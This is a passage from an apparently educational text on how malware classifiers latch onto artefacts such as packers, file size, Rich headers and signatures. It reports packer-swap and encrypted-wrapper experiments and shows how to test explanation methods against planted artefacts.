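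When a classifier fails on samples from a new source, the analyst has to find out which difference caused it to fail. Datasets that group samples by type of change make this easier. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) describes one called ERMDS, which has about 106,000 samples in separate sets for obfuscation of the source code, obfuscation of the finished program, and packing. A classifier that fails only on the packed set has a different weakness from one that fails on all three.

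### Planting an artefact

All these tests look for artefacts that happened to be in the data, but an analyst can also plant one and so know the right answer in advance. Aghakhani and colleagues packed benign training files with four of their packers and malicious ones with the other five. For the test they swapped the packers, so that benign files had the packers found only on malware in the forest's training data, and vice versa. They repeated this for every way of dividing the packers.

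Accuracy on the swapped files was between 0.01% and 12.57%, whereas guessing would have given about 50%. A result close to zero means that the verdicts followed the packer almost perfectly, whatever the program inside did. In a separate test, the forest identified each of the nine packers with a precision and recall of 99.99%.

The swap shows what the classifier relied on without using an explanation method, so the analyst can use the same classifier to test one. The explanation should point to traces of the packer, such as its stub or the section names it creates. The analyst would also need a control classifier, trained on files where both classes use all the packers equally. If the method highlights the stub just as strongly in the control, it is responding to the file and not to the classifier's reliance on the packer.

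This planted artefact was extremely strong, because the packer determined the label in every training file. Natural artefacts are weaker. QQSV occurred in 69% of the benign files and 8% of the malware in the first mix. A check that finds a perfect artefact could still miss one as weak as QQSV, so analysts should plant the artefact at several strengths, for example in 60%, 80% and 100% of one class, and record the weakest version the check detects.

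One control removes all meaningful content from the programs and measures the classifier's remaining accuracy. Aghakhani's team wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program with AES and puts the result in a wrapper that is otherwise the same for every program. A static classifier should do no better than chance on these files, but a random forest was 72.67% accurate. It was using file size and entropy, because the benign programs in the collection were larger.

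Without those two features, accuracy fell to 56.85%. The classifier still did better than chance because the researchers had chosen its byte and string features from a collection containing more malware than benign files, which favoured features found in malware. When they chose the features again from a balanced set, accuracy fell to 50%. Each step exposed an artefact that would have been hard to notice if the classifier had plenty of other evidence to use.

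### When an artefact is useful evidence

An artefact can be useful for classification. Most of Aghakhani's packers left some information about the original program intact, and the forest used it. When one packer was held out, the most important features came from the headers of .CAB files, a Windows archive format, stored among a program's resources. These features occurred in 39% of the benign files in the wild collection and 4% of the malware. An archive header is harmless and doesn't prove that a program is benign, but in that collection it was good evidence that it was.

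Such evidence no longer helps once a packer removes it. The version information in a program's resources was also useful, until the test files were packed with kkrunchy, which strips it out. The false alarm rate on those files was 83.06%.

The team trained one random forest on all the features of files collected in the wild and another on only their Rich headers, then tested both on benign files packed with a single packer.

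| Packer | Files that keep the Rich header | False alarms, all features | False alarms, Rich header only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | All | 74.85% | 8.44% |
| Themida | All | 43.41% | 12.23% |
| MPRESS | 20% | 89.93% | 100% |
| kkrunchy | 20% | 100% | 100% |

A random forest using only the header, which records the tools used to build a program, did far better than one using all 56,543 features when the packers kept the header. When the packers usually removed it, the header-based forest flagged every benign file as malicious. The good results may also partly reflect memorisation, because the packed files were made from the wild collection. Unless the team excluded the training programs from the test, the forest could have been trained on the same headers.

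The relationship between a feature and malware can even reverse from one packer to another. The size of a program's initialised data was the most important header feature for eight of the nine packers. Malware had more initialised data than benign software after packing with Themida or tElock, but less after packing with Petite or MPRESS. A classifier that learned from Themida-packed programs to associate more initialised data with malware would therefore be wrong about programs packed with Petite.

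A missing signature is the most familiar case, and the certificate fragment from the third mix is a rough stand-in for a signature. The fragment was absent from 96% of the malware and 37% of the benign files, so its absence is 2.6 times as likely in malware as in benign files. If half the files an analyst receives are malicious, a missing fragment raises the probability that a file is malicious from 50% to 72%. If one file in 100 is malicious, the probability rises from 1% to only 2.6%. A missing fragment is reasonable evidence to combine with other signs, but far too weak to justify a verdict alone.

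The link between having a signature and being benign is also easy to break, because a program's signature can change while its behaviour stays the same. A small developer may not pay for a certificate, and a criminal may use a stolen one. A classifier that uses signatures should also be tested separately on unsigned benign programs and signed malware, the two groups for which signatures are misleading.
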